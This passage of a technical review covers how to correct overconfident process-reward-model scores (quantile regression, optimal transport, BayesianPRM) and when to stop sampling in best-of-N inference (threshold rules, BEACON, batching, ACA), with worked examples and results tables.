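| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.4% | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 0.237 | 0.152 | 2.7% | 0.284 | 0.078 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 69.7% | 0.155 | 0.141 | 9.3% | 0.401 | 0.087 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9% | 0.098 | 0.086 | 8.9% | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67.3% | 0.131 | 0.091 | 7.8% | 0.476 | 0.076 |
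| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 0.110 | 0.086 | 14.1% | 0.508 | 0.069 |

Most of the error before correction is overestimation. Park and colleagues report a positive Brier score, which counts only the cases where the reward model's score is too high. This positive part makes up 71% to 92% of the ordinary Brier score on MATH500, depending on the generator, and at least 96% on AIME.

The weakness of the generator explains only part of the pattern in the calibration error. On MATH500 the error is largest for the weakest generators, as the decomposition would suggest. On AIME, however, it is largest for the two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, one of which is the most accurate of the six, and smallest for Llama-3.2-1B, which solves almost nothing. The gap between the mean score and the mean success rate cannot exceed the expected calibration error, so the PRM must have given Llama-3.2-1B's AIME prefixes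 a mean score of about 0.24 or less. The PRM apparently gives much of that model's work low scores, but gives higher scores to failed attempts by better generators.

Qiao and colleagues tested the change of generator more directly. Their PRM learned from labels produced by the InternVL2.5 family of models, and they checked its scores against continuations from InternVL2.5-2B, the smallest generator they used. The scores were too high on average even on UniGeo, a set of geometry problems like those in the training data. They were further off on MathVision, which the PRM had not seen. The UniGeo result is cleaner evidence about the effect of changing the generator, because the MathVision problems were also new to the PRM.

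### Quantile regression

Park and colleagues correct the PRM by training it a little more on outputs from the generator that will be used in the search. Their calibration set uses 500 questions from the MATH training data. The generator writes eight solutions to each question, then eight continuations from every prefix of every solution, and a program records the share of each prefix's continuations that succeed. At 20 steps per solution, that is about 640,000 continuations, and the process would have to be repeated for a different generator.

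They then replace the PRM's last layer with one that outputs the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the success probability. The 10% output should lie below the true value nine times in ten, which makes it a lower confidence bound. All three outputs start at the PRM's original score. They adjust the rest of the network only slightly, using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

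The loss treats errors in the two directions differently. For an output r at quantile level β and an observed share y, it is:

- β × (y − r) if the output is too low
- (1 − β) × (r − y) if the output is too high

For the 10% output, the loss is 0.18 when the output is 0.2 too high and only 0.02 when it is 0.2 too low. Raising the output slightly therefore reduces the average loss only while more than nine in ten similar prefixes have an observed share above it, so it settles where about one in ten lies below. For the 50% output, the two losses are equal, so it settles at the median.

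The method would distinguish between the two cookie openings that both scored 0.60. With exact labels, its 10% output would be the lower of each opening's two possible success probabilities, which is 0.55 for the familiar opening and 0.25 for the unusual one.

With only eight continuations per prefix, though, the observed shares vary much more than the success probabilities. For the familiar opening, the 10% quantile of the observed share is 3 out of 8, or 0.375. The lower output is too low because it reflects sampling noise in the labels as well as uncertainty about the prefix, so a program that relies on it will generate more than it needs to.

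Park and colleagues also describe how to turn the lower output into a bound with a known error rate. They train on one part of the calibration set and, on the other part, record how far the output exceeds each observed share. They then lower the output enough to cover 90% of these excesses, so a new observed share falls below the bound at most 10% of the time. This holds only if new prefixes come from the same distribution as the calibration set. Prefixes from AIME problems don't, and neither do prefixes that a search has selected for their high scores.

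The correction reduced the expected calibration error for all six generators on both benchmarks. The reduction on MATH500 was small for the two Qwen-2.5 generators, whose errors were already modest. But a variant of the measure that weights every bin equally rose slightly for Qwen-2.5-7B and R1-Qwen-7B.

The AIME results are more striking because the calibration set contained no AIME problems. For R1-Qwen-7B, the error fell from 0.508 to 0.069. The near-zero error for Llama-3.2-1B is weaker evidence than the results for the other generators, because Llama-3.2-1B succeeds so rarely that predicting zero for every prefix would also be almost perfectly calibrated.

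### Why temperature scaling fell short

Temperature scaling is a correction that requires much less computation. It divides the log-odds of a score, log(r / (1 − r)), by a constant T and converts the result back to a probability. With T = 2, a score of 0.90 becomes 0.75 and a score of 0.99 becomes 0.91. Developers choose the T that gives the lowest calibration error on a calibration set.

Temperature scaling leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged because its log-odds are zero, so no value of T can move a score from above 0.5 to below it. If a PRM gives 0.9 to an AIME prefix from which one continuation in ten succeeds, temperature scaling can't lower the score below 0.5, which is still far above the correct value of 0.1.

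Two other standard methods don't have this limit. Isotonic regression fits a non-decreasing step function from scores to observed success rates, and histogram binning replaces each score with the observed success rate of its bin. But like temperature scaling, they use only the score. If prefixes scored 0.9 succeed 70% of the time on MATH and 10% of the time on AIME, all three methods must give both groups the same corrected value, which will be close to 0.7 if the calibration set comes from MATH.

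In Park and colleagues' comparison, the simple methods often helped with weak generators such as Llama-3.2-1B, whose scores were consistently too high, but they typically failed on AIME. Quantile regression can use the PRM's hidden state, its internal representation of the prefix, which carries information about the kind of question and how far the solution has progressed.

### A whole quantile function

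Quantile regression has two weaknesses. The levels must be chosen before training, so a program that later needs the 25% quantile has to estimate it from the neighbouring ones or retrain. The method also fits each level separately, so the 20% output can fall below the 10% output. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) avoids both problems by learning a function that gives every quantile.

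The method uses optimal transport, the theory of how to move one distribution onto another with the least total movement, measured here by squared distance. Suppose the scores 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 must move to the success rates 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8. Keeping them in order gives a total squared distance of 0.36 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.53. Sending 0.7 to 0.4 and 0.8 to 0.1 instead gives 0.09 + 0.49 + 0.01 = 0.59. On a line, the plan with the smallest total always preserves order, so it matches each quantile of the first distribution to the same quantile of the second.

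Ma and colleagues train a network to produce this map from the PRM's score and hidden state, using observed success rates as the target. The map is the slope of a function that the network's design forces to be convex. That slope never decreases, so the quantiles cannot cross. The network can compute the quantile at any level without retraining.

With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the method reduced expected calibration error by an average of 69.5% on MATH500 and 51.6% on AIME. Their version of quantile regression reduced it by 47.1% and 25.2%. On AIME, large errors remained for most generators. For R1-Qwen-7B, for example, the error was still 0.423, down from 0.770.

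These figures don't show that optimal transport beats the method of Park and colleagues, whose corrected error was 0.069 for the same generator and PRM. For their quantile-regression baseline, Ma and colleagues trained a single linear layer on stored hidden states, with 11 quantile levels, instead of fine-tuning the PRM. Their uncorrected errors are also much higher than those of Park and colleagues, so the numbers are comparable only within each paper. The MATH500 results include problems from the training set. For point estimates, optimal transport used the mean of its distribution while quantile regression used the median, which puts quantile regression at a disadvantage on the Brier score because the mean minimises squared error.

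Results with two other PRMs were weaker. Optimal transport helped on average with ReasonEval-7B but made Qwen-2.5-7B's calibration worse. With the Math-Shepherd PRM, it raised the average error on AIME by 48%, and the quantile-regression baseline raised it by 56%. For R1-Qwen-7B, the error rose from 0.220 to 0.550. Ma and colleagues attribute such failures to PRMs whose scores contain little reliable information, and note that the method is sensitive to a shift between training and test problems. A correction learned on MATH can therefore make a PRM's calibration worse.

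### Weighting an ensemble and tilting it down

Qiao and colleagues propose BayesianPRM, which can work without labels from the generator in use. It has 20 output heads on one shared network, each paired with a small fixed random network that keeps the heads different. They train the heads on 80% of VisualPRM400K-v1.1 and use the rest to learn how to weight the heads.

The first weighting gives more weight to heads that predict well. Suppose two heads score a prefix at 0.9 and 0.5, and 12 of its 16 continuations succeed. That result is about 1.9 times as likely if the true success rate is 0.9 as if it is 0.5, so if the heads start with equal weights, Bayes' rule changes them to 0.65 and 0.35. A new prefix has no such count, so a separate network learns from the held-out data to predict the weights from the hidden state and the 20 scores. In effect, it learns which heads tend to do well on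 which kinds of prefix.

The second weighting tilts the result towards lower scores. The program multiplies each head's weight by exp(−r/t), where r is the head's score and t is a temperature, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. Take two equally weighted heads that score 0.9 and 0.5, with t = 0.4:

- exp(−0.9/0.4) = 0.105, which becomes a weight of 0.27
- exp(−0.5/0.4) = 0.287, which becomes a weight of 0.73

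The estimate falls from 0.70 to 0.27 × 0.9 + 0.73 × 0.5, or about 0.61. A lower temperature gives more weight to the lower score. Qiao and colleagues use 0.05, at which the estimate would be almost exactly 0.50, the lower of the two scores.

If both heads score 0.9, they get the same factor, so their weights stay equal and the estimate is still 0.9. When the heads differ only moderately, the tilt lowers the estimate by roughly their variance divided by the temperature. The correction therefore depends on how much the heads disagree, which mostly reflects the first part of the error, the difficulty of predicting the labelling generator. But the tilt is meant to correct the second part. If all the heads have accurately learned the labelling generator's success probability, they agree, and the tilt doesn't lower the estimate to account for a weaker generator's lower chance of success.

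The tilt can still help on average if the heads disagree more on the unfamiliar problems where overestimation is worst. Qiao and colleagues tested this on four benchmarks of questions with images, with InternVL3-8B as the generator, and the table gives averages. In the last five rows, the held-out labels came from InternVL3-8B, and each PRM was trained on 80% of the data before correction.

| Method | Source of held-out labels | Expected calibration error | Best-of-16 accuracy |
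|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PRM | none | 0.257 | 55.0% |
| BayesianPRM | InternVL2.5 family | 0.186 | 56.5% |
| BayesianPRM | InternVL3-8B | 0.126 | 56.8% |
| Quantile regression | InternVL3-8B | 0.187 | 56.0% |
| Temperature scaling | InternVL3-8B | 0.290 | 54.5% |
| Isotonic regression | InternVL3-8B | 0.280 | 55.1% |
| Histogram binning | InternVL3-8B | 0.297 | 54.4% |

Without labels from the generator in use, BayesianPRM reduced the calibration error by more than a quarter. BetaPRM, which does not adjust for a change of generator, had an error of 0.286, slightly higher than the standard PRM's. Most of BayesianPRM's remaining error was overestimation, with a positive Brier score of 0.148 out of 0.173. Labels from the generator in use helped much more, as the two BayesianPRM rows show.

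Both weightings improved accuracy. Removing the reliability weights lowered average accuracy by about 0.6 points, and removing the tilt lowered it by about 0.8. Each removal lowered accuracy on all four benchmarks, which is better evidence than the difference on any single benchmark, because those differences are often no larger than the variation between training runs. A plain average of the heads reached 55.4% accuracy.

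Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that the tilt can only lower scores and that someone has to set its temperature by hand. A temperature of 0.1 was best on one of the four benchmarks but gave lower accuracy than 0.05 on the others. If the generator is stronger than the one used for labelling, scores may already be too low, and the tilt would lower them further.

### When a correction changes the ranking

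BayesianPRM's calibration error fell by a third when the held-out labels came from the right generator, but its best-of-16 accuracy rose by only a quarter of a point. A PRM can be well calibrated and still rank solutions poorly, or the reverse. Park and colleagues found that ReasonEval-7B was fairly well calibrated from the start but ranked solutions poorly. When its scores were used to pick the best of 64 R1-Qwen-7B solutions on MATH500, accuracy was 62.8%, compared with 75.6% for a single sample. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B was poorly calibrated at first but reached 86.4%.

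If a correction depends only on the score and always gives higher scores higher corrected values, it keeps the candidates in the same order. It therefore matters for stopping rules and budgets, but not for picking the top score.

This guarantee applies to one score per candidate. If a program averages the scores of all the steps, as Qiao and colleagues do, correcting each step first can reorder whole solutions. Suppose one solution has two steps scored 0.70, and another has steps scored 0.95 and 0.43. Their averages are 0.70 and 0.69. Temperature scaling with T = 2 changes the averages to 0.60 and 0.64, so the second solution now ranks higher. Ranking solutions by their lowest step score avoids this reordering. Isotonic regression and histogram binning can also create ties, because they give many different scores the same corrected value.

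Corrections that use the hidden state can change the ranking of prefixes even when each has a single score. Suppose two prefixes score 0.80 and 0.75, but the hidden state indicates that the first belongs to a kind of problem where the PRM usually scores far too high. If the corrected values are 0.35 and 0.60, the second prefix now ranks higher. This can happen even with optimal transport, because its map is guaranteed not to decrease only for a fixed hidden state, and the two prefixes have different ones.

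Such a change helps if the correction has picked up a real difference between the prefixes, and hurts if it has fitted noise in the calibration set. Park and colleagues and Ma and colleagues avoid the risk by using the corrected score only to decide how many solutions to sample and the original score to choose among them, so their best-of-N results don't test whether the corrected scores rank solutions better. In the method of Park and colleagues, using both scores takes little extra computation because LoRA allows one pass through the network to give both. BayesianPRM does rank with its corrected scores, and its gain of 1.5 points over the standard PRM is some evidence that a correction based on hidden states can improve the choice of solution as well as the calibration.

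## When to stop sampling complete solutions

Best-of-N generates the same number of solutions for every problem, but a program that scores each solution as it arrives can decide each time whether to generate another. To do this, it needs the smallest expected gain in score that would justify another sample, and an estimate of how much the next sample is likely to improve on the best one so far.

The economist Martin Weitzman solved a general version of this problem, called Pandora's box, in the 1970s. A searcher faces closed boxes, each with a random prize and a fee for opening it. The searcher knows the distribution of the prizes, can stop at any time, and keeps the best prize found. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) applies this to language models. Each sample is a box, the verifier's score is the prize, and the compute used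 to generate the sample is the fee. All the samples for a problem come from the same generator, so the boxes are identical and the only decision is when to stop.

### The threshold rule

If the best score so far is z, another sample helps only if it scores above z. Weitzman's rule finds the z that satisfies

average of max(v − z, 0) = c

where v is the random score of the next sample and c is the price of generating it. The program then samples until a score reaches that z. Below the threshold, one more sample is worth more than it costs. Above it, one more sample is worth less, and this stays true because the best score so far can never fall. The program therefore never needs to look more than one sample ahead.

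Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, derive the rule using ranks instead of raw scores. A solution's rank is the share of the generator's solutions to the same problem that the verifier would score lower. If there are no ties, the ranks of random solutions are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of raw scores.

If the best rank so far is z, the next sample beats it with probability 1 − z, by (1 − z)/2 on average when it does. The expected gain is therefore (1 − z)²/2, and setting this equal to c gives

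z = 1 − √(2c)

Suppose the program draws another sample only if the expected gain in the best rank is more than 0.02. It then stops once a sample's rank reaches the threshold of 0.8. If the first three samples have ranks of 0.35, 0.62 and 0.88, the expected gain after the second is 0.38²/2 = 0.072, so the program continues. After the third it is 0.12²/2 = 0.007, so the program stops.

One sample in five has a rank above 0.8, so a program that stops at the first such sample generates five on average. The accepted sample's rank is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.8 and 1, so its mean is 0.9. The mean rank of the best of N samples is N/(N + 1), so fixed best-of-N needs nine samples to reach the same mean.

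Jacobson and colleagues show that the saving in samples at equal mean rank is 1/2 − 1/(2N), which approaches one half as N grows. No other stopping rule can reach a given mean rank with fewer samples on average. The number of samples varies a lot between runs, with a fifth stopping at the first sample and about 11% taking more than ten.

The rank rule draws an average of five samples per problem, even on problems the generator never solves, where the extra samples only help it find one of the better-scoring wrong solutions. A rule based on raw scores can avoid this waste if the scores are calibrated. Suppose the scores for such a problem are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. With the same penalty of 0.02 per sample, the stopping threshold falls to 0.037 and the program stops after an average of 1.6 samples.

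Jacobson and colleagues use ranks because the scores in their tests are not comparable between prompts. They note that where scores are comparable, as with estimates of correctness, applying the rule to raw scores optimises average accuracy instead. Raw scores need the corrections for optimism because the program compares differences between them with the penalty for generating another sample.

A program can also use a predicted success probability to set the number of samples before it starts, but then it cannot adjust that number based on the scores.

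### Learning the distribution while sampling

In practice, the distribution of scores for a new problem is unknown, so the program has to estimate it from the same samples it generates while deciding when to stop. If the estimated threshold is too high, the program generates a few unnecessary samples, which improve the estimate, but if it is too low, the program stops before more samples can correct it.

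Kalayci and colleagues use an upper confidence bound on the threshold, so the program stops only when its best score exceeds the highest threshold that is still plausible. For scores that follow an exponential distribution with mean μ, the threshold is μ × ln(μ/c), where c is the penalty for each sample. With a mean of 1 and a penalty of 0.05, the threshold is 3.0. If the first few samples are also consistent with a mean of 1.5, the program uses 1.5 × ln(30) = 5.1, and this bound falls towards 3.0 as it draws more samples.

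The paper proves that for exponential scores, as long as the confidence bound holds, the expected loss compared with knowing the distribution is at most about μ, ignoring logarithmic factors. The best achievable average payoff, after subtracting the penalty for each sample, equals the threshold. In this example the threshold is 3.0, so a loss of about 1 would be substantial. The guarantee is most useful when the penalty per sample is very small, because a smaller penalty raises the threshold.

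Real scores bring a further difficulty. The verifiers in these experiments are reward models trained on people's preferences between pairs of responses, and a score that is high for one prompt can be ordinary for another. Kalayci and colleagues convert each score v into an acceptance rate:

acceptance rate = min(2eᵛ / (eᵛ + e^κ), 1)

Here κ is a benchmark, the estimated 99th percentile of the generator's scores for that prompt. The fraction eᵛ / (eᵛ + e^κ) comes from the Bradley–Terry model of preferences and estimates the probability that a person would prefer a response that scores v to one that scores κ. Doubling the fraction gives a response at the benchmark a rate of 1. A response one point below the benchmark gets 0.54, and a response two points below gets 0.24.

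The practical algorithm works as follows:

1. Generate a minimum number of responses and score them.
2. Exponentiate the scores, find their median, and compute how far the values above the median exceed it on average. This average excess defines an exponential curve for the upper tail.
3. Calculate a low and a high estimate of the average excess by subtracting and adding a margin.
4. Use the low estimate to set the benchmark κ and the high estimate to model the score of the next response.
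5. Convert the modelled scores to acceptance rates and find the threshold at which the expected gain equals the price.
6. Stop if the best response so far reaches the threshold. Otherwise generate one more and return to step 2.

The margin in step 3 is the average excess multiplied by √(ln n × ln(1/δ) / n), where n is the number of responses and δ controls how cautious the bound is. With δ = 0.1, the margin is 73% of the average excess after ten responses and 33% after a hundred. The algorithm assumes that responses are independent and that the exponentiated scores above the median follow an exponential distribution. Only the tail matters for finding a maximum, so a poor fit to the lower half does no harm. The proof doesn't cover this version, whose margin uses a simpler formula that counts all n responses even though only the upper half enter the average.

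A variant uses a target acceptance rate instead of a price, for users who know what quality they want but not what a sample is worth to them. It sets the benchmark from the high estimate, because a benchmark that is too low would make the best response look better than it is and end the search too soon.

Kalayci and colleagues tested the method on 100 prompts each from AlpacaFarm and HH-RLHF, two collections of general instructions and conversations. They used two verifiers and four generators with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each combination of prompt, generator and verifier, they generated 960 responses and replayed them in 100 random orders.

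At targets of 0.75 or higher, the adaptive method needed 15% to 35% fewer responses than fixed best-of-N to reach the same average acceptance rate, and the reduction grew as the target rose. When both methods used the same average number of responses, the adaptive method found the higher-scoring response in more than 54% of comparisons at most settings of the per-response penalty, counting ties as half.

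In both tests, fixed best-of-N used a different N for each prompt, matched to the adaptive method's results on that prompt. The savings therefore come from stopping when a prompt's samples happen to score well and continuing when they don't. They don't include the gain over a single N for all prompts that comes from drawing fewer samples on easy ones. A third test compared the method with a single N, chosen with hindsight for each generator. In nearly all cases, the adaptive method had a higher reward after subtracting a penalty for the samples it used.

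### BEACON and the Normal model

*BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that the scores for a problem follow a Normal distribution with unknown mean and spread. The program starts with no information about either and updates its estimates after each sample. It needs no training or data from other problems.

It begins with three samples. After k samples it has a mean m and an estimated spread σ, which works out as the ordinary standard deviation of the scores multiplied by √(1 + 1/k). The extra factor allows for the uncertainty in the mean. The program then expresses the best score as a number of spreads above the mean, (best − m)/σ, and looks up an index for this value in a table. It continues if

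index > c/σ

and otherwise returns the best solution. The index is the highest price, measured in spreads, at which another sample is still worth buying.

Each new sample also changes the program's estimate of the distribution, so looking only one step ahead isn't enough here. The table accounts for this change and for the number of samples still permitted. The program computes the table once and reuses it for every problem with the same maximum number of samples.

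The decision about the last permitted sample is the easiest to calculate by hand. If the program has three scores and can draw only one more sample, the index is (√(2 + a²) − a)/2, where a is the standardised best score. Suppose the scores are 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, and the penalty per sample is 0.1, which Wan and colleagues recommend as a default. The spread σ is 0.23 and a is 0.87, so the index is 0.40. The penalty divided by σ is 0.43, which is greater than the index, so the program stops. If the scores are 0.2, 1.2 and 2.2, a and the index are the same, but σ is 1.15 and the penalty divided by σ is only 0.09. The program draws the fourth sample, because another sample has a better chance of a large improvement when scores vary more.

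Scores are not always close to normally distributed. Sometimes a few responses score far below the rest, which would inflate the estimated spread. To prevent this, when a score falls below the 1st percentile of the predicted distribution, the program replaces it with the current mean before updating its estimates. It does not change unusually high scores.

Wan and colleagues tested BEACON on three sets of mathematics problems (MATH500, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023), with a maximum of 32 samples. The table gives average accuracy with Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the verifier.

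| Generator | Single sample | Best-of-32 | BEACON | Samples used by BEACON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 20.0% | 33.4% | 32.8% | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.0% | 55.2% | 54.0% | 6.5 |
| Grok-3-Mini | 89.0% | 95.5% | 94.8% | 5.0 |

BEACON used 51% to 84% fewer samples than best-of-32 and lost 0.6 to 1.2 points of accuracy. The savings can exceed half because BEACON's chosen solutions score lower on average and the later samples in a batch of 32 add little. With Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the mean standardised score was 1.78 for BEACON and 1.85 for best-of-32. Comparing the two methods at the same average number of samples is fairer, and BEACON was more accurate in that comparison.

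Rules that stop once enough answers agree used even fewer samples but were less accurate. One of them, Adaptive-Consistency, averaged 4.6 samples and 49.3% accuracy with Qwen2.5-7B. It also needs no verifier, whereas BEACON scored each solution with a model ten times the generator's size, and its sample counts leave out that computation. With an 8-billion-parameter verifier, BEACON reached the same 54.0% accuracy using 7.0 samples.

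### Waiting time and batches

Generating solutions one at a time saves computation but takes longer. If a server has spare capacity, generating nine solutions in parallel takes about as long as generating the slowest of them, while generating five in turn takes about five times as long as generating one. Jacobson and colleagues consider sequential generation impractical for online services, where using half the computation rarely justifies a wait twice as long.

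Sampling in small batches recovers most of the lost time. When the best rank so far is z, a batch of N new samples raises it on average by

N/(N + 1) − z + z^(N+1)/(N + 1)

For batches of three with a penalty of 0.02 per sample, the expected gain from a batch equals its total penalty, 0.06, at a threshold of about 0.785. The table compares this batch procedure with the two earlier procedures. The last column subtracts the total penalty for the samples from the mean rank.

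| Procedure | Average samples | Average rounds | Mean rank | Mean rank minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time, stop at 0.80 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Batches of three, stop at 0.785 | 5.8 | 1.9 | 0.90 | 0.785 |
| Best-of-9 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.72 |

Batches of three cut the number of rounds by more than half and added less than one sample. Wan and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they ran BEACON in batches with LLaMA-3.2-3B. Batches of four made BEACON 2.31 times as fast and raised the average from 15.8 samples to 17.2. Batches of eight made it 2.85 times as fast but used 19.4 samples and 65% more memory. Accuracy rose by 0.6 and 0.8 points, probably because of the additional samples.

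Jacobson and colleagues also penalize waiting time. The time a batch takes depends on how busy the server is and how long the responses are, so a fixed threshold stops too early when the server is fast and too late when it is slow. Their rule allows at most two batches. The program generates the first batch, records the scores and the time taken, and uses that time to predict how long a second batch would take. For each possible size of the second batch, it takes the expected gain in rank and subtracts a penalty for the samples and the expected wait. It then generates a batch of the size with the largest result, or stops if no result is positive.

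Suppose the best rank in the first batch is 0.8, and the program deducts 0.005 for each additional sample and 0.01 for each second of waiting. If the wait doesn't depend on the size of the batch, the best size for the second batch is eleven. Eleven more samples would raise the expected best rank by 0.122. Deducting 0.055 for the samples leaves a gain of 0.067, so the program generates the second batch if it expects to wait less than 6.7 seconds.

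The true rank of the best response is unknown, so the program estimates it by fitting a tail to the first batch, much as Kalayci and colleagues do. With a first batch of 15, this fit overestimates the rank by about 0.02 on average, which would make the program stop too often. A regression model trained on scores from other prompts corrects the estimate and predicts a Beta distribution for the true rank. The program averages the expected gain over this distribution. Using only the mean rank would understate the gain, because the gain rises faster at low ranks than it falls at high ones.

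In simulations with four generators, three verifiers and the same two collections of prompts, Jacobson and colleagues measured how many samples could be saved while matching the mean rank of best-of-40. With no penalty for waiting, the two-batch rule saved 10.1% of the samples. It would have saved 25.0% using the true ranks, and deciding whether to stop after each sample, also using the true ranks, would have saved 48.75%. Estimating the rank from a single batch therefore loses more than half of what two batches could save.

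The next table adds a price on waiting. Cost here means the number of samples plus the waiting time converted into samples.

| Effect of batch size on waiting time | Price of one second | Saving with a fixed threshold | Saving when the first batch's time is used |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 samples | −0.3% | 0.5% |
| None | 100 samples | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Partly proportional | 10 samples | −0.5% | 2.6% |
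| Partly proportional | 100 samples | −0.1% | 2.6% |
| Fully proportional | 10 samples | 10.3% | 14.0% |
| Fully proportional | 100 samples | 9.9% | 28.2% |

Splitting one large batch into two has little benefit if batch size does not affect the wait. It helps most when the server processes responses one after another, because splitting then adds no time. These results assume that waiting times vary widely and that the first batch's speed perfectly predicts the second's. The advantage shrank when the prediction was weaker, and nobody has yet tested the rule on a live server.

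### When the provider charges per sample

Providers often charge users for everything the model generates, and users usually can't tell whether all of it was necessary. In *Strategic Self-Consistency*, Qiu, Artola Velasco and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) show that publishing a stopping rule doesn't prevent overcharging, even if users check the provider's record against the rule. A dishonest provider can generate samples beyond the point where the rule ends the search and arrange the record so that every sample appears necessary.

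Their main experiments use majority voting and stop sampling once the leading answer is far enough ahead. On AIME problems with Llama-3.2-3B, the provider could add a median of 5 samples per problem and a mean of 101. On easier grade-school problems, the median was 0 and the mean 13.5. Most users would pay little or nothing extra, while a few would pay for hundreds of unnecessary samples. The provider can add the most samples on hard problems, where the model's answers are more evenly divided.

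These figures already allow for an auditor who applies the most powerful statistical test to a single record and accepts a false alarm rate of up to 10%. The provider can run the same test and stop adding samples before the test would raise an alarm. Combining evidence from many records would make repeated overcharging harder to hide.

Qiu and colleagues also tried a simple version of adaptive best-of-N that stops at the first score above a fixed level, and found that a provider could add samples with this method too. They did not test the upper-confidence method or BEACON, and left designing an audit for best-of-N to future work.

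### A high score is not a correct answer

Every score-based rule in this section treats the verifier's score as the value of a solution. These rules account for uncertainty about what the next sample will score, but not about whether the scores so far are right. More samples improve the estimate of the score distribution but provide no evidence about the verifier's mistakes, because the same verifier scores all of them.

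Suppose that 5% of a generator's solutions to the cookie problem wrongly assume that a batch is one dozen, and that the verifier fails to detect the mistake and ranks these solutions above all others. With a threshold of 0.8, the accepted solution's rank is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.8 and 1. The wrong solutions hold the ranks above 0.95, so a quarter of runs end with one of them. If the first sample is one of these solutions, the program stops after that sample instead of the average of five.

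Lowering the penalty per sample to 0.005 raises the threshold to 0.9, and the program then generates ten samples on average. The mean rank improves from 0.90 to 0.95, but the share of runs that end with a wrong solution rises to half. Fixed best-of-N has the same weakness, and best-of-9 would return a wrong solution in 37% of runs. How many samples a program can take before accuracy falls depends on how common such errors are.

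The verifier can also make the opposite mistake and give a low score to a correct solution, for example because the solution takes the unusual step of calculating 1.5 cookies per batch. The program then wastes samples by continuing, and may return a different solution.

BEACON can respond differently to an over-scored solution, though the result may be no better. Suppose three solutions score 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, and then a wrong one scores 3.0. The higher best score alone would favor stopping, but the estimated spread also jumps from 0.23 to 1.02, so the expected gain from one more sample is about 0.17. This exceeds the 0.1 required to continue, so BEACON keeps sampling. It will still return the wrong solution unless a later one scores above 3.0. The filter for extreme scores doesn't help, because it only replaces low ones.

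Neither Kalayci and colleagues nor Jacobson and colleagues could detect this problem, because both groups measured success by the verifier's own scores. Wan and colleagues did check answers on mathematics problems, and the small losses of accuracy they found suggest that early stopping did little additional harm with those verifiers. They acknowledge that systematic errors in the verifier's scores could make BEACON stop at the wrong time. They suggest including the disagreement among an ensemble of verifiers in its estimates, so that the decision to stop would also depend on how uncertain the scores are.

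## Stopping on a reliable winner and reworking doubtful steps

Adaptive Computation Allocation (ACA) uses a verifier's reported uncertainty to decide when to stop and where to generate next. Li and colleagues designed it for BetaPRM, which gives each step a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ. ACA stops when the best solution so far outscores every other by more than a margin that depends on the uncertainty of their scores. Otherwise it picks a competing solution, cuts it at a doubtful step and generates new continuations from there.

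### The stopping test

ACA begins with four complete solutions. Each has a score S and an uncertainty U, both averaged over its steps:

S = average of (μ − 0.5σ)

U = average of σ

The solution with the highest score is the leader. ACA computes a lower confidence bound, S − cU, for the leader and an upper confidence bound, S + cU, for each rival, where the constant c sets their width. ACA stops if the leader's lower bound is above every rival's upper bound. Otherwise, it generates four more solutions and repeats the test, up to a total of 16 solutions.

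Suppose c is 1, the leader has a score of 0.78 and an uncertainty of 0.05, and the strongest rival has a score of 0.62 and an uncertainty of 0.06. The leader's lower bound is 0.73 and the rival's upper bound is 0.68, so ACA stops. If the rival's uncertainty were 0.15 instead, its upper bound would be 0.77. The rival could then plausibly be better, so ACA would continue and rework it.

In their experiments, Li and colleagues set c to 0.3, which makes the bounds much tighter. In the second case the bounds would be 0.765 and 0.665, so ACA would stop there too.

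### Cutting and restarting a rival

When the test fails, ACA picks the rival with the highest upper bound and cuts it at the first step where μ − σ is below 0.3. If there is no such step, it cuts at the step with the largest σ. It then generates the next four solutions from the text before the cut.

The uncertain rival above might be this wrong solution to the cookie problem:

| Step | μ | σ | μ − σ |
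|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 2 = 8 dozen | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 8 × 10 = 80 cookies | 0.535 | 0.25 | 0.285 |
| 80 ÷ 16 = 5 cookies each | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

ACA cuts the solution at the second step, keeps "8 dozen", and generates four new continuations. Any continuation that contains "8 × 12 = 96" can still reach the correct answer. Restarting there also saves tokens, because the generator doesn't write the first step again.

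ACA cuts at the wrong step only if the verifier scores that step as doubtful. If BetaPRM had given "8 × 10 = 80" a mean of 0.90 and a σ of 0.03, ACA would have cut at the last step instead, and all four continuations would have started from 80 cookies.

### Accuracy and tokens

Li and colleagues tested ACA with two BetaPRMs, one built on InternVL2.5-8B and the other on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The generator was InternVL2.5-8B in every test. The paper doesn't state the sizes of the test sets, but the reported percentages fit 304, 150, 3,940 and 1,000 problems. The table uses those sizes to convert the gains over best-of-16 into numbers of problems.

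| Verifier's base model | Benchmark | Best-of-16 | ACA without early stopping | ACA | Gain in problems | Tokens saved by ACA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | MathVision | 25.0% | 24.0% | 26.3% | 4 of 304 | 30% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | OlympiadBench | 15.3% | 15.3% | 16.7% | 2 of 150 | 17% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | MathVerse | 44.5% | 43.0% | 45.6% | 44 of 3,940 | 34% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | MathVista | 60.9% | 60.2% | 62.2% | 13 of 1,000 | 30% |
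| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVision | 24.7% | 24.3% | 26.6% | 6 of 304 | 29% |
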